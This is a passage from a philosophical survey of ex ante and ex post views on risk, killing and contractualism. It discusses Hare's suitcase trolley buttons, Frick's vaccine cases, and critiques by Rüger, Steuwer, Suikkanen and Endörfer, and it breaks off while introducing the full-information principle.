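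When you press all three buttons, someone falls in front of a trolley that is heading for the other two. This looks much more like the footbridge case, but the falling suitcase would have stopped the trolley even with only sand in it. If A was on the footbridge and you had pressed only *b* and *c*, sand would have stopped the second trolley, saving B and C, and A would have stayed safely above the first track. So B and C didn't need A's body. In Thomson's 1985 discussion, the surgeon needs the healthy young man because the five patients would die if he vanished. By that test, pressing all three buttons does not use anyone.

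Changing the details can't fix this. Suppose only a suitcase with a person in it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If you move A alone, A will certainly die, either by falling or because the sand fails to stop the trolley. It is then no longer true that pressing *a* is good for A whatever else you do, so the second premise is false. More generally, the premise requires that moving A make no difference to what happens to B and C, so their survival can't depend on A being in the falling suitcase. Acts that each affect only one person cannot add up to a rescue in which some people live only because of what the agent does with someone else's body.

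Someone whose constraint forbids only this kind of use can therefore press all three buttons and still refuse to push when the rescue needs a body. They would deny the sixth step, that the two cases should get the same verdict. Kowalczyk thinks it plausible that the verdicts should agree because the outcomes are the same, but part of the dispute is whether only outcomes count. The position is still uncomfortable, because A, B and C each have the same chance of dying in both cases, and the defender would have to tell them that they may have the better odds only if the machinery works in the right way.

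A broader constraint against killing in general can't avoid the problem this way. Pressing all three buttons is certain to kill somebody, and a defender of the broader constraint has to say at what point the permissible acts became an impermissible one. The near certainty of a death can't be enough. A surgeon who performs 300 operations, each with a 1 percent risk of killing the patient, has about a 95 percent chance of killing at least one, yet we don't think the surgeon should stop at some point to avoid this. The buttons differ because their risks are linked, so that exactly one person must die. It is hard to see why that link should matter so much to A, whose own chance of death is the same with or without it.

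### How bad it is to be killed

The argument also assumes that the footbridge death is not much worse for the victim than the other death would be. Kowalczyk cites Nagel, Samuel Scheffler and Derek Parfit in support, and notes that Nagel and Scheffler both credit the point to T. M. Scanlon.

Thomson disagreed, but her example compared being seized for one's organs with dying after a long illness. In the suitcase case, both deaths are sudden and caused by a trolley, so most of what makes her example persuasive is missing. Being used would have to make such a death more than twice as bad to outweigh A's better odds. Kowalczyk allows that being killed as a means may be bad for a person in some way, but thinks the victim may still be no worse off on balance than after an accidental death.

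Suppose, then, that how one is killed matters little to the victim. Pressing *a* is then clearly good for A, which supports the first premise. And if A has hardly any reason to care whether someone kills A or merely lets A die, a constraint that treats the two so differently does not seem to exist for A's sake. We cannot explain the constraint by saying that A should care because being killed would wrong A, since that already assumes the constraint.

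A defender can reply that violating someone's rights need not leave them worse off. A thief who takes money that you would have lost anyway has still wronged you. This is a good reply to the suggestion that rights always protect welfare, but it is less effective against a single press of a button. If you refused to press it, you would be telling A, the only person affected, that you had left A with twice the risk of death out of respect for A's rights. Kowalczyk says that such a refusal shows "causal fetishism", meaning more concern for impersonal causal structure than for the person. Someone who refuses to push A in Transparent Footbridge can credibly say that they refuse because they care about A, but he thinks that someone who refuses the single press cannot.

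### Interests and consent

If the press is good for A, A would presumably agree to it, and Hare has a separate argument that appeals to this. Pleasant, in *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem*, describes it using the version with six people, all friends of the agent. If you could phone all six, each would tell you to push, because none of them knows who is on the footbridge and pushing would improve each one's odds. The person on the footbridge would be one of the six, so you would have the victim's consent.

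Pleasant objects that this consent is not informed. Suppose you could also speak directly to the person in the suitcase on the footbridge, and could understand their muffled answer without recognizing the voice. That person would then know where they were, and would refuse if they cared only about surviving. Pleasant claims that when an agent has two honest ways of asking, only the one that gives the person more information can yield informed consent.

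To support this, Pleasant describes a doctor with five patients who need the same operation. It is certain to succeed for four of them, but the fifth has a genetic disorder that lowers the chance of success to 75 percent. The doctor has forgotten which patient has the disorder. All five have said they will accept the operation if it has at least a 95 percent chance of success, which is exactly the average chance across the five. The doctor could look up the records, but instead tells the patients only that one of them has the disorder, and they all agree to the operation.

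The doctor does seem to have done something wrong. But by checking the records, the doctor could give four patients the operation they want and let the fifth decide, so nobody has to lose anything. In the suitcase example, by contrast, asking the person on the footbridge gives a veto to the only person who now stands to lose, and the other five die if that person uses it. Pleasant acknowledges that if you phoned people first to ask which method they preferred, they would choose the phone, but replies that a person who has not heard a relevant fact has not given informed consent, even if they did not want to hear it. That may be right about the word "informed", but it is less clear that an agent disrespects people by following the procedure they all prefer.

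If you can't ask anyone, Pleasant thinks you should imagine how each person would answer if they knew they were on the footbridge. This standard is too strict. Hardly anyone would agree to a bet they knew they would lose, but that doesn't make it wrong to accept their bets. Pleasant grants that consent by phone is informed if you can't speak to the person on the footbridge, and that Hare's main argument may survive the objection.

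It may survive because the composition argument appeals to what is good for people, not to what they would say, and these can differ. Suppose you phone A, B and C, and B, out of principle, tells you not to push. With the buttons, you can respect this by pressing only *a* and *c*, so that B keeps the higher risk and the other two get the lower one. With the lever, you must either override B or let B's refusal determine the odds for everybody. Pressing the buttons and pushing the lever therefore give people the same prospects but are not equivalent if consent also matters.

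This also makes the first premise somewhat less plausible. Doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would be good for that person. The premise is most plausible when the person can't be asked and has never refused. Thomson's David, for example, is unconscious, and the doctor may amputate his leg because doing so is good for him. A, B and C are in the same position if nobody can reach them. But the amputation saves David, whereas the push leaves one of the three dead. The button case is meant to show that this difference doesn't matter, because pressing *a* is in A's interest beforehand even though it could also leave A dead.

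### What you will press later

Kowalczyk accepts Hare's conclusion about Opaque Footbridge but not this argument for it. He objects that whether you should press *a* may depend on what you will do afterwards. Suppose you know that if you press *a*, you will go on to press *b* and *c*, and that if you don't, you will press neither. All three people then have a 1/3 chance of death if you press *a* and a 2/3 chance if you don't. This makes your choice about A's button the same as the choice about the lever. An ex post deontologist thinks you should not push the lever, so Hare cannot assume that you should press *a*.

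This difficulty arises only if pressing *a* changes what you do with the other two buttons. Pressing *a* then affects people other than A, even though the button itself moves nobody else. If you are going to press both *b* and *c* in any case, or neither, pressing *a* helps A and makes no difference to the others.

On his website, Hare describes *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, a 2016 paper he wrote with Brian Hedden, as an argument against theories on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. But the later presses are difficult to set aside here. If pressing *a* will lead you to press *b* and *c*, B and C have as much at stake in your first choice as A does, and someone who wants to do what is best for people should not ignore that.

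Having you press all the buttons at once would not help either. You would have no later choices to predict, but you would be choosing among eight combinations, and a defender of constraints could insist on judging the combination of all three presses as a single act that is sure to kill someone. They could say that the individual presses do not settle whether this act is permissible. Hare needs a reason why someone who accepts each press must accept all three together, and Kowalczyk later supplies one with a timer that puts the choices in a fixed order.

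### When you know who is on the footbridge

Nothing so far implies that you should push in Transparent Footbridge. Deciding whether to press button *a* would then mean choosing between certain death and certain survival for A, and if A is on the footbridge, you should not press it. But in the book, Hare argues that you should sometimes kill even when you know who is where. Harman explains the method, which he calls a morphing argument, using an example with Amy, Brian and Celia.

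Hare's argument uses a long series of possible worlds. In the first, you spare Amy, who lives a long life, and Brian and Celia die. In the second, the person in Amy's position is slightly more like Brian but lives just as long, the person in Brian's position is slightly more like Amy and still dies, and Celia lives a little longer. The changes continue in small steps until the last world, in which you kill Amy, and Brian and Celia live long lives. Each step is better for somebody and worse for nobody, so Hare thinks that a decent person will prefer each world to the one before. If your preferences are transitive, so that preferring Y to X and Z to Y means preferring Z to X, you must prefer the last world to the first.

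Somewhere along the series you stop letting two people die and start killing one. Hare needs this not to affect what a decent person prefers, and he uses the gorilla suit to show that it doesn't. Harman tests this by comparing two situations. In one, you cut off Joe's arm because nothing else will save his life. In the other, you lie to Joe to cheat him out of a job he wants, so that you can have it. You act rightly in the first and wrongly in the second, but Joe is better off in the second. If decent people prefer the situation in which they act rightly, they will stop preferring the next world in Hare's series once it involves killing. If they prefer the one in which Joe is better off, they will sometimes have to act against their preferences. Harman grants that the second answer makes preference irrelevant to action in a surprising way, but it also fits the common thought that it can be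 wrong to make something happen even if it would be better if it happened.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds another gap in the argument. You might have to prefer each world to the one before it when all of them are available, but usually you can choose only between the first and the last. On some views about what we owe to particular people, the missing options matter because choosing the first world failed someone only when those options were available. The same objection could apply to the move from the buttons to the lever, since the lever doesn't let you help A alone.

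Hare also accepts that incommensurability limits the morphing argument. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. The reviewer gives the example of someone who would rather save Andy in two and a half hours than in three, but has no preference between saving Andy in two and a half hours and saving Ben in three. If Andy and Ben were exactly tied, the half hour would settle the matter. Hare calls such attitudes insensitive to sweetening, and discusses the trouble they cause in *Take the Sugar*. If you know a great deal about two people, you may regard their lives this way, and then you can no longer build a series of steadily better options leading from one to the other. As Harman puts it, Amy is safe from having to be killed if you know enough about her, even without love or friendship.

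Kowalczyk finds the same explanation in the 2016 article. When you know who is in which suitcase, you have to weigh A's life against the lives of B and C, and the more you know about these people, the harder it is to rank one outcome above the other. Your reasons to push and not to push are incommensurable, and you may do either. When you don't know who is where, you instead compare each person's chances if you push with their chances if you don't. The same life is on both sides of each comparison, so its details don't affect the result.

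Hare suggests that an agent in the transparent case needs some way to break the deadlock, and that not intervening "is as good a tiebreaker as any". Kowalczyk objects that this makes constraints far weaker than most of their defenders think. Setiya doubts that it could matter whether you know the people well or have just met them.

C's whole life is also a much larger sweetener than half an hour, so it is not obvious that A's life is still incommensurable with the lives of B and C together. If it is, the reason has nothing to do with killing. It would apply equally if A were on one island, B and C were on another, you knew all three well, and you could row to only one island. You would then be free to save A and leave B and C to die. And if nonintervention is only as good as any other tiebreaker, someone whose policy is to push whenever that saves more people does nothing wrong in Transparent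 Footbridge, and A has no more right to complain of being pushed than B and C have to complain of being left on the track.

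## Frick's contractualism and the difference between identified and statistical victims, 2015–2025

Hare argues from acts that affect one person to an act that affects a group. Frick (2015) argues similarly about vaccines in *Contractualism and social risk*. But he works within contractualism, a theory whose defenders usually deny that small benefits to many people can outweigh a great loss to one.

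T. M. Scanlon set out his contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is right if one can justify it to each person individually by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Each of the others can complain only of one headache, so Ann has the strongest complaint and you should save her. If the strongest complaints on the two sides are equal, Scanlon favors the side with more of them.

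Usually, though, nobody knows in advance whom an act will harm. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles of this kind work only for a handful of odd cases. She thinks they would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary activities that put others at some risk. An airline will almost certainly kill somebody eventually, and that person's complaint will be stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to take the train.

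Contractualists disagree about how to deal with this. Ex post contractualists compare the complaints that people will have once the harm has happened. They count a complaint against death at full strength if someone is going to die, even if nobody knows who it will be. Ex ante contractualists compare the complaints that people have beforehand and discount each one by how unlikely the harm is, so a 1/1,000 risk of death gives someone a complaint a thousandth as strong as certain death would. Scanlon began with the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

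### Three vaccines

In Frick's main example, as Rüger describes it, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we can produce only one kind of vaccine.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyzes one of each child's legs | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Gives each child, independently of the others, a 999/1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1/1,000 chance of death | A 1/1,000 risk of death | Death |
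| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but is useless for 1,000 children whose names we know | Certain death | Death |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1 and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, whereas an ex post contractualist prefers vaccine 1 to both of the others. With vaccine 2 we should expect about 1,000 deaths, and someone will almost certainly die. According to Rüger, Frick thinks that pointing this out misses the difference between knowing that someone will die and there being someone who we know will die. Vaccine 3 has identified victims, particular people we know will die, while vaccine 2 has statistical victims, an unknown few within a larger group.

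Frick's argument for vaccine 2 begins by supposing that only one child, Ann, has the virus. Rüger puts a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralyzed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann, and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If you care only about what is best for her, you should give her vaccine 2. Every other child faces the same odds, so vaccine 2 gives each of them a better prospect too. Whatever happens, you can tell each child that you did what was in that child's interest, which you could not say if you had chosen vaccine 1.

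Rüger treats this as an argument for ex ante Pareto and lists Hare's 2016 article among similar arguments. But Frick's example differs from the suitcases in two ways. First, the children's outcomes are independent, so giving Ann vaccine 2 doesn't affect anyone else, and Frick needs nothing like Hare's buttons to separate the gambles. Second, the children who die are killed by a virus that the vaccine failed to stop, not by the person who chose the vaccine. One could therefore accept all of Frick's conclusions about vaccines and still refuse to topple a suitcase.

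Frick and Hare also differ when no option is best for everyone. Frick then favors the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest, so he prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. A thousand children would die under vaccine 3, while the other 999,000 could complain about vaccine 1 only that it would leave each of them with a paralyzed leg. In the transparent case, Hare appeals to incommensurability instead.

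### Whether a million gambles are different from one

Ex post contractualists reply that among a million children somebody is sure to die, and that this person's complaint counts in full. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, reports Frick's answer that if Clara is the only patient, takes vaccine 2 and dies, she has no complaint about the choice. It would be odd if she had one in the mass program merely because another child would have died had she been luckier. Frick thinks that giving her a complaint for this reason amounts to adding up the complaints of different people across different possible worlds.

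Suikkanen mentions Michael Otsuka and Sune Holm as defenders of the ex post side on this point. Their side can point out that the children's outcomes are independent, so if Clara had lived, no other child would have died in her place. The ex post view therefore should not rest on the idea that someone else would have died. Its defenders could say instead that Clara's death gives her the same complaint in both cases, but that we can foresee that treating her alone will probably leave nobody with such a complaint, while treating a million children is practically certain to leave someone with one.

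The trouble is that whether a treatment is permissible then depends on how many patients one person is deciding for. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, shows this with a pollutant that will cause each of California's 40 million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralize it but give each resident a 1 in 40 million chance of death. If the state government decides, the chance that at least one person will die is about 63 percent, which may be enough for an ex post contractualist to forbid the chemical. If each county decides for itself, every resident's risk and benefit stay the same, but Santa Barbara, with 450,000 residents, faces only about a 1 percent chance of a death and may use the chemical. Every other county of that size or smaller may do the same, and larger counties can be divided.

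An ex post contractualist could reply that Scanlon's test applies to general principles. A county official would then have to consider what would happen if every county followed the same principle, and would reach the same verdict as the state. But Clara's doctor would also have to consider every other doctor with a patient like Clara, and might no longer be allowed to give her vaccine 2, even though the single case was supposed to be the easy one.

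### Plans with a second stage

Scanlon's original reason for rejecting the ex ante view was that it seems to allow plans that improve everyone's prospects but turn out terribly for a few people. Suppose a disease will kill 1,000 people in a population of a million, but lethal experiments on 100 people chosen by lot would produce a cure. A rule requiring the experiments would cut everyone's risk of death from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000, so nobody seems to have a reason to reject it beforehand.

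Frick answers with what he calls the decomposition test. As Suikkanen explains it, a plan that involves several voluntary acts is acceptable only if one can justify each act to each person at the time of that act. The test resembles what decision theorists call sophisticated choice, in which one chooses now in light of what one will choose later. The lottery for the experiments passes because everyone has the same small chance of selection, but the experiments themselves fail. By then the doctors face a particular unwilling person, who will certainly die if they go ahead and has about a 1/1,000 risk of death if they let her go. If the doctors let her go, everyone else loses only protection from a 1/1,000 risk. Her complaint is therefore by far the strongest, and the fairness of the lottery does not weaken it.

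Under Frick's test, the workmen's odds in the morning have no weight once the trolley is moving. Thomson takes the opposite approach in *The Realm of Rights*, where those odds justify turning the trolley in the afternoon.

But the test protects people less than it might appear to. In the experiments, a known person faces death, while those who would benefit face small risks. In Harris's survival lottery, the patients are known too. Y and Z are already dying when the computer picks A, and each has as strong a complaint against death as A does. If contractualists consider only how much each person stands to lose, the complaints are tied, and Scanlon's rule for ties favors the two over the one. The doctors may then kill A without appealing to the earlier lottery. The same reasoning applies to Transparent Footbridge, where two deaths are also weighed against one.

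Ex post contractualism about harm also gives no support to ex post deontology, despite its name. In the final outcomes of Opaque Footbridge, one person has a complaint against death if you push, and two people do if you don't. Neither ex ante nor ex post contractualism can explain why it is wrong to kill one person to save two unless being killed gives a person some further ground for complaint.

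Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, mentions Rahul Kumar's distinction between two kinds of objection to a principle. People may object because of the burdens it will place on them, or because of the kind of conduct it permits, whatever the consequences. A healthy person could object in the second way to a principle that lets doctors kill people for their organs.

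The verdict in the suitcase case depends on how this objection works under uncertainty. One could treat being killed as a harm like any other, which A should discount by its probability. A could then object to the push only if being killed were more than twice as bad as the other death. Or one could say that A objects to being someone whom others are permitted to kill. A has that status whether or not A is on the footbridge, so there is no probability to discount by, and the objection might rule out the push even though the push improves A's odds. This second view is close to Kamm's account of inviolability.

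An ex ante contractualist could take either course, and the vaccination cases don't settle which, because nobody in them kills anyone. Frick's answer about the experiments shows that he would protect an identified person even after a lottery that was good for everybody. Ex ante and ex post deontologists would both say the same.

### Hiding the result of the lottery

The decomposition test also depends on what people know at the second stage. Steuwer discusses a version of the Second World War bomber story taken from Anatol Rapoport. Airmen at one base had a 1/4 chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown one-way missions with heavier bomb loads, the other half could have stayed behind, and each man's chance of survival before the draw would have risen to 1/2. The plan fails the test because at the second stage the commanders would be ordering particular men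 to certain death.

Steuwer then changes the story so that every pilot takes off, and neither the pilots nor the commanders know which planes carry the bombs. Pilots who discover at the first target that their planes are empty fly on to another base. When the commanders give the order, each pilot has a 50 percent risk of death instead of 75 percent. Frick's view may therefore allow the order, although Steuwer thinks the new plan is just as objectionable as the old one.

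Nir Eyal has suggested that the original plan seems wrong because the commanders would themselves be killing the pilots. Steuwer tests this by supposing that saboteurs have left some of the planes short of fuel, and that the commanders only have to decide whether to call off the mission. He still objects to letting it go ahead. If he is right, the objection has little to do with a constraint against killing.

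It is less clear that he is right about the hidden draw. The pilots would presumably vote for it, since it doubles their chances, and a commander who refused would have to explain to each pilot why that pilot had to fly at the worse odds. Frick can also limit what people may achieve by hiding information. He considers a vaccine that will fail for some children whom only a very expensive test could identify, and says that we may use it without testing because there are "justifiable limits on the resources" we must spend on finding out. Commanders who could read the loading records can't appeal to such limits. In Opaque Footbridge, though, the information is unavailable to everyone, and not because someone has hidden it.

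### Jones and the other miners

Frick also defends giving priority to identified people when interests conflict from the start. In his example, as Rüger reports it, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money would make the mine safer for 100 other people, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average, the improvements would save two lives.

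If the choice were between rescuing Jones and reducing only Bob's risk from 3 percent to 1 percent, we should obviously rescue Jones. Each of the 100 miners has the same complaint as Bob. Since contractualists may not add these complaints together, none outweighs Jones's, and we should rescue him. Frick thinks that ex post contractualists must let Jones die, because they would expect two more miners to die if he were rescued.

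Rüger denies this. Two is only the average number of lives that depend on the improvements, and he puts the chance that at least two do at about 60 percent. An ex post contractualist can take that into account and rescue Jones. Rüger also points out that Frick's argument favors Jones because he is in greater danger than any other miner, not because we know who he is, so it gives identified people no general priority. In Opaque Footbridge everyone faces the same danger, so the argument does not apply.

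If there are 1,000 other miners, the improvements would save 20 lives on average. Frick accepts that ex ante contractualism goes too far if it still requires us to rescue Jones, and suggests supplementing it with other principles, such as one that gives weight to the total loss of life. Rüger finds this ad hoc. The ex post view needs no such supplement here, since the improvements would almost certainly save more than one person. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly argued that when saving the greater number conflicts with saving those most at risk, ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

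### Lost names and glass boxes

Rüger's main objection concerns cases where the victims' identities are fixed but unknown. Suppose we have tested the million children and found that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Each child now has a 999/1,000 chance of survival with vaccine 3, as with vaccine 2. Frick would therefore have to allow vaccine 3, which he rejected when we had the names. Rüger thinks the missing names can't matter so much, since the same number of children would die either way.

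To support this, Rüger imagines two vaccines, each of which will fail for a different, unknown group of 1,000 children. We pick one at random, and before we use it we learn the names of the children it won't help. Rüger thinks we should not switch to the other vaccine, because that would favor the first group over the second for no good reason. Frick's view seems to require the switch, because the 1,000 children we can now name face certain death, and switching would replace this with a 1/1,000 risk for everyone. This is a strong objection, because neither vaccine has changed and we had already chosen between them fairly.

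In another case, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. If you tell him to shoot at the last box, the hostage inside will die and the others will be unharmed. If you tell him to shoot at the other 25 boxes, their thicker glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will disfigure the hostages inside, leaving them at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. If you refuse to decide, everyone dies. When you can see that Zeta is in the last box, every contractualist will say you should spare her, since nobody else has a complaint nearly as strong.

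Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. If the villain shoots at the last box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, it is (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26, or about 9.52. Everyone has a better prospect if you choose the last box, so Frick's view tells you to let someone die to spare 25 people a fairly minor injury. Rüger says this is aggregation by another name, and the arithmetic supports him. With *m* hostages besides the one in the last box, shooting at the last box gives everyone a better prospect when 0.5*m* > 10, or *m* > 20, which is the same threshold a utilitarian would get by adding up the injuries.

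Frick describes his approach as counting the numbers without aggregating, which fairly describes what each hostage does. As the number of boxes grows, Zeta becomes less likely to be in the last one, and at some point she would rather take that chance than an almost certain injury. She is weighing two things that might happen to her and need not consider anyone else's injury. People make similar choices when they drive to a pharmacy for headache medicine. Rüger answers, correctly, that adding hostages doesn't make any of the injuries worse, or the death any less bad for the person who dies. But he still has no reply to the hostages, who would all ask for the option he forbids.

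Rüger's own view also has a drawback, since in the first example it favors vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralyzed leg. He says that ex post contractualists can use Frick's remedy, which is to appeal to the overall loss of well-being when the consequences are this bad. But he admits to misgivings about the remedy because it gives contractualism too small a role, and these misgivings apply to the ex post view as much as to Frick's.

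### The luckless and the doomed

Steuwer tries to keep the ex ante view without making so much depend on whether victims can be named. He uses a series of cases, most of them from Otsuka, in which a government must deal with a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. Under one option, a man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg. The alternatives each expose 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million risk of death per person, so each alternative causes one death on average.

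| Case | How the alternative may kill | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | One unknown Californian has a genetic trait that makes the dust fatal | 100 percent |
| Wheel | A truly random roulette wheel picks one person to die | 100 percent |
| Guns | Each person faces a separate gun with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | 63 percent |
| Gas | There is a 1 in 40 million chance that a gas will kill everyone | 1 in 40 million |

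Frick's view treats the four alternatives alike. No Californian has more than a trivial complaint in any of them, so the government should spare Bob's leg. An ex post contractualist instead compares Bob's complaint with that of whoever turns out worst off. Someone is certain to die in Dust and Wheel, but in Gas even the worst-off person has only a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so the government may take the risk. Steuwer concludes that ex post contractualists, who accuse their opponents of neglecting statistical victims, also give different weights to the same expected loss of life.

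Steuwer separates Dust from the other three cases. If the government releases the dust, a particular person who already has the genetic trait will certainly die. She is doomed, and her complaint counts in full even though we can't name her. In Wheel, nobody is doomed, because "the Californian whom the ball will hit" does not yet refer to anyone. Whoever the ball hits will be merely luckless. Steuwer calls the view objective ex ante contractualism because it discounts a complaint only for chances that exist in the world, not for our ignorance of settled facts. He thinks a contractualist should be able to justify an act to the person with the trait whether or not anybody knows her name.

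Steuwer supports the distinction with John Broome's remark that people who lose a fair lottery have less to complain about than people who could never have won. One objection is that everything may be determined in advance, in which case there would be no luckless victims. Steuwer replies that chance depends on the level at which we describe things. The exact force of a toss may determine how a coin lands, but no agent can choose that exact force. The agent can only choose to toss the coin, and given that choice, either result is possible.

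In Opaque Footbridge, the suitcases have already been shuffled, so whoever is on the footbridge is doomed if you push, and the two on the track are doomed if you don't. On Steuwer's view, the case is therefore no different from Transparent Footbridge. But if a random machine shuffled the suitcases only after you had committed to pushing, everyone would have a real 1/3 chance of death instead of a real 2/3 chance, and pushing would be in everyone's interest even by his standard. What you may do could then depend on whether the shuffle happens a minute before you act or a minute after. A would find this hard to accept, because A's odds look the same either way and A took part in a fair shuffle in both cases. Steuwer could answer, as he does about the pilots, that an earlier chance doesn't justify a later act.

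Steuwer's view still gives statistical victims less protection than many people would want. He would spare Bob's leg even if the roulette wheel killed ten of the 40 million Californians, a risk of 1 in 4 million for each. He points out that none of them would be entitled to avoid such a small risk if doing so meant that Bob lost his leg. Each would have to call Bob an ambulance, for instance, even with a 1 in 4 million chance of being run over by it. He thinks enough expected deaths could override Bob's complaint, just as most defenders of constraints would allow a killing to prevent a catastrophe.

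### Living under a risk

Suikkanen's compromise instead keeps the ex post standpoint but lets people complain afterwards of having lived under a risk, as well as of any harm they suffered. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can complain of the danger even if the gun doesn't fire, and of both the danger and the harm if it does.

A child given vaccine 1 can complain of a paralyzed leg and of having faced certain paralysis, while a child who dies after receiving vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a small risk of it. Suikkanen thinks the first pair of complaints could outweigh the second, which would let an ex post contractualist choose vaccine 2.

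This works only if the risks count for a great deal. On Rüger's scale, a paralyzed leg is a loss of 2 and death is a loss of 10. If we measure each risk by its expected harm, the risks are worth 2 and 0.01. The totals are then 4 for vaccine 1 and 10.01 for vaccine 2, so vaccine 2 still comes out worse. To change the result, a risk would have to count for slightly more than four times its expected harm. Suikkanen doesn't fix the weight, and argues only that some version of his view will match whatever the right verdicts are. That makes the view hard to refute, but the verdicts then have to come from somewhere else. Smith's complaint is persuasive because the gun might not have fired, but it is difficult to see what a child whose leg is certain to be paralyzed suffers from the risk in addition to the paralysis.

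### Compensation before and after the harm

The children who die after receiving vaccine 2 had stood to gain from it, but Endörfer asks what we owe people who bear a risk purely for the benefit of others. In Endörfer's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path, loses his left arm to falling airplane debris. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury.

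Airlines could pay $500,000 to everyone the debris injures, or they could pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing later. Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents to each person and an expected total cost of $5 million. If the advance payment were a dollar, a risk-neutral person would prefer it. So an ex ante contractualist apparently can't object if the airlines then tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already had his dollar. Endörfer thinks this would be callous.

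One reply is that people are averse to risk and would want the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would accept a somewhat larger advance payment instead. Another reply is that we have a separate duty to help injured people. He answers with a dilemma. If the duty only requires us to take Jeb to a hospital, the callousness remains. If it requires help worth as much to Jeb as the $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit flying on the same terms, and their opponents can no longer accuse them of forbidding too much.

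An ex ante contractualist could also use the decomposition test. Refusing to pay Jeb after the accident is a separate act, and the airlines would have to justify it to him then, when he has lost an arm and paying him would cost each contributor very little. The earlier dollar doesn't justify the refusal, just as the fair lottery didn't justify the experiments. Endörfer's dilemma also applies to this reply, but only for harms that money can compensate. No payment can compensate the children who die after vaccine 2, so ex post contractualists would still have to forbid the vaccine or find another way to permit it.

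The test also offers limited protection to the person on the footbridge, because the push kills them. A's better odds from a push are like an advance payment, which may seem as inadequate as Jeb's dollar if A turns out to be the one who falls. But Jeb is still alive when the airlines decide whether to pay him, so they must justify that decision to him too. In Opaque Footbridge, you make no further decision after the push. The test requires only that you can justify the push to each person when you act, and at that point A, B and C would all prefer that you push.

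## Whether to decide as one would with full information, 2010–2020

A, B and C would all ask you to push in Opaque Footbridge, but one of them would ask only because that person doesn't know who is on the footbridge. Defenders of constraints can use this in an argument of their own.

1. If A is on the footbridge and you know it, you must not push. The same is true of B and C.
2. One of the three is on the footbridge.
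3. If you know that you would have to refrain whatever the facts turned out to be, you must refrain now.
4. So you must not push.

The first premise is the constraint in Transparent Footbridge. The third is a form of the full-information principle, on which you should choose now as you know you would rightly choose if you had all the facts. This is hard to deny in everyday cases. If a doctor would prescribe rest whether an X-ray showed a sprain or a small fracture, the doctor can prescribe rest without the X-ray.

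Ex ante Pareto has the opposite implication, and each side can accuse the other of choosing a dominated option. Supporters of ex ante Pareto can point out that refusing to push gives each of the three people a stochastically dominated prospect. Defenders of constraints can reply that pushing is dominated state by state if we rank options by permissibility rather than by how any one person fares, since refraining is permissible in each of the three states and pushing is not. Neither side has made a mistake, because the first compares people's prospects and the second compares the options in each state.

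Nobody can consistently accept all three of ex ante Pareto, the full-information principle and a constraint in Transparent Footbridge. Permissivists give up the constraint, ex post deontologists give up ex ante Pareto, and ex ante deontologists have to give up the full-information principle. If killing someone counts as heavily as ten deaths, then in Transparent Footbridge pushing is as bad as ten deaths and refraining is as bad as two. In Opaque Footbridge, pushing is as bad as ten deaths whoever is on the footbridge, so its expected badness is still ten, and that of refraining is still two. Pushing is therefore worse in both cases, as it would be with any fixed weight above two. This means ex ante deontologists can't give killing a fixed moral weight. They have to say that the weight falls when nobody knows who will die, and explain why.

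### The screening case and the two medicines

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the full-information principle and use it against ex ante Pareto. They begin with the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision to recommend against routine mammograms for all women aged 40 to 49. Screening can detect cancer early, but the tests and follow-up tests cause some physical and psychological harm. The Task Force judged that for each woman the expected harms modestly outweighed the expected benefits. Yet routine screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off. Not screening gave every woman a slightly better prospect, but it also meant more early deaths and more inequality.

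To isolate the conflict, they use a simpler case with numbers. Adam and Bill, both ten years old, will soon go blind from natural causes. Teresa, a stranger, can make one medicine and give it to both. A fully sighted life has a utility of 1, a life with a considerable visual impairment (being able to read newsprint only with difficulty) has 0.8, and a life with a severe impairment has 0.65. A gamble has a higher expected utility for a child exactly when an ideally rational guardian, thinking only of that child, would prefer it, so these utilities already reflect any reasonable caution about risk. The two states in the table are equally likely.

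| Medicine | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 for each |
| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 for each |
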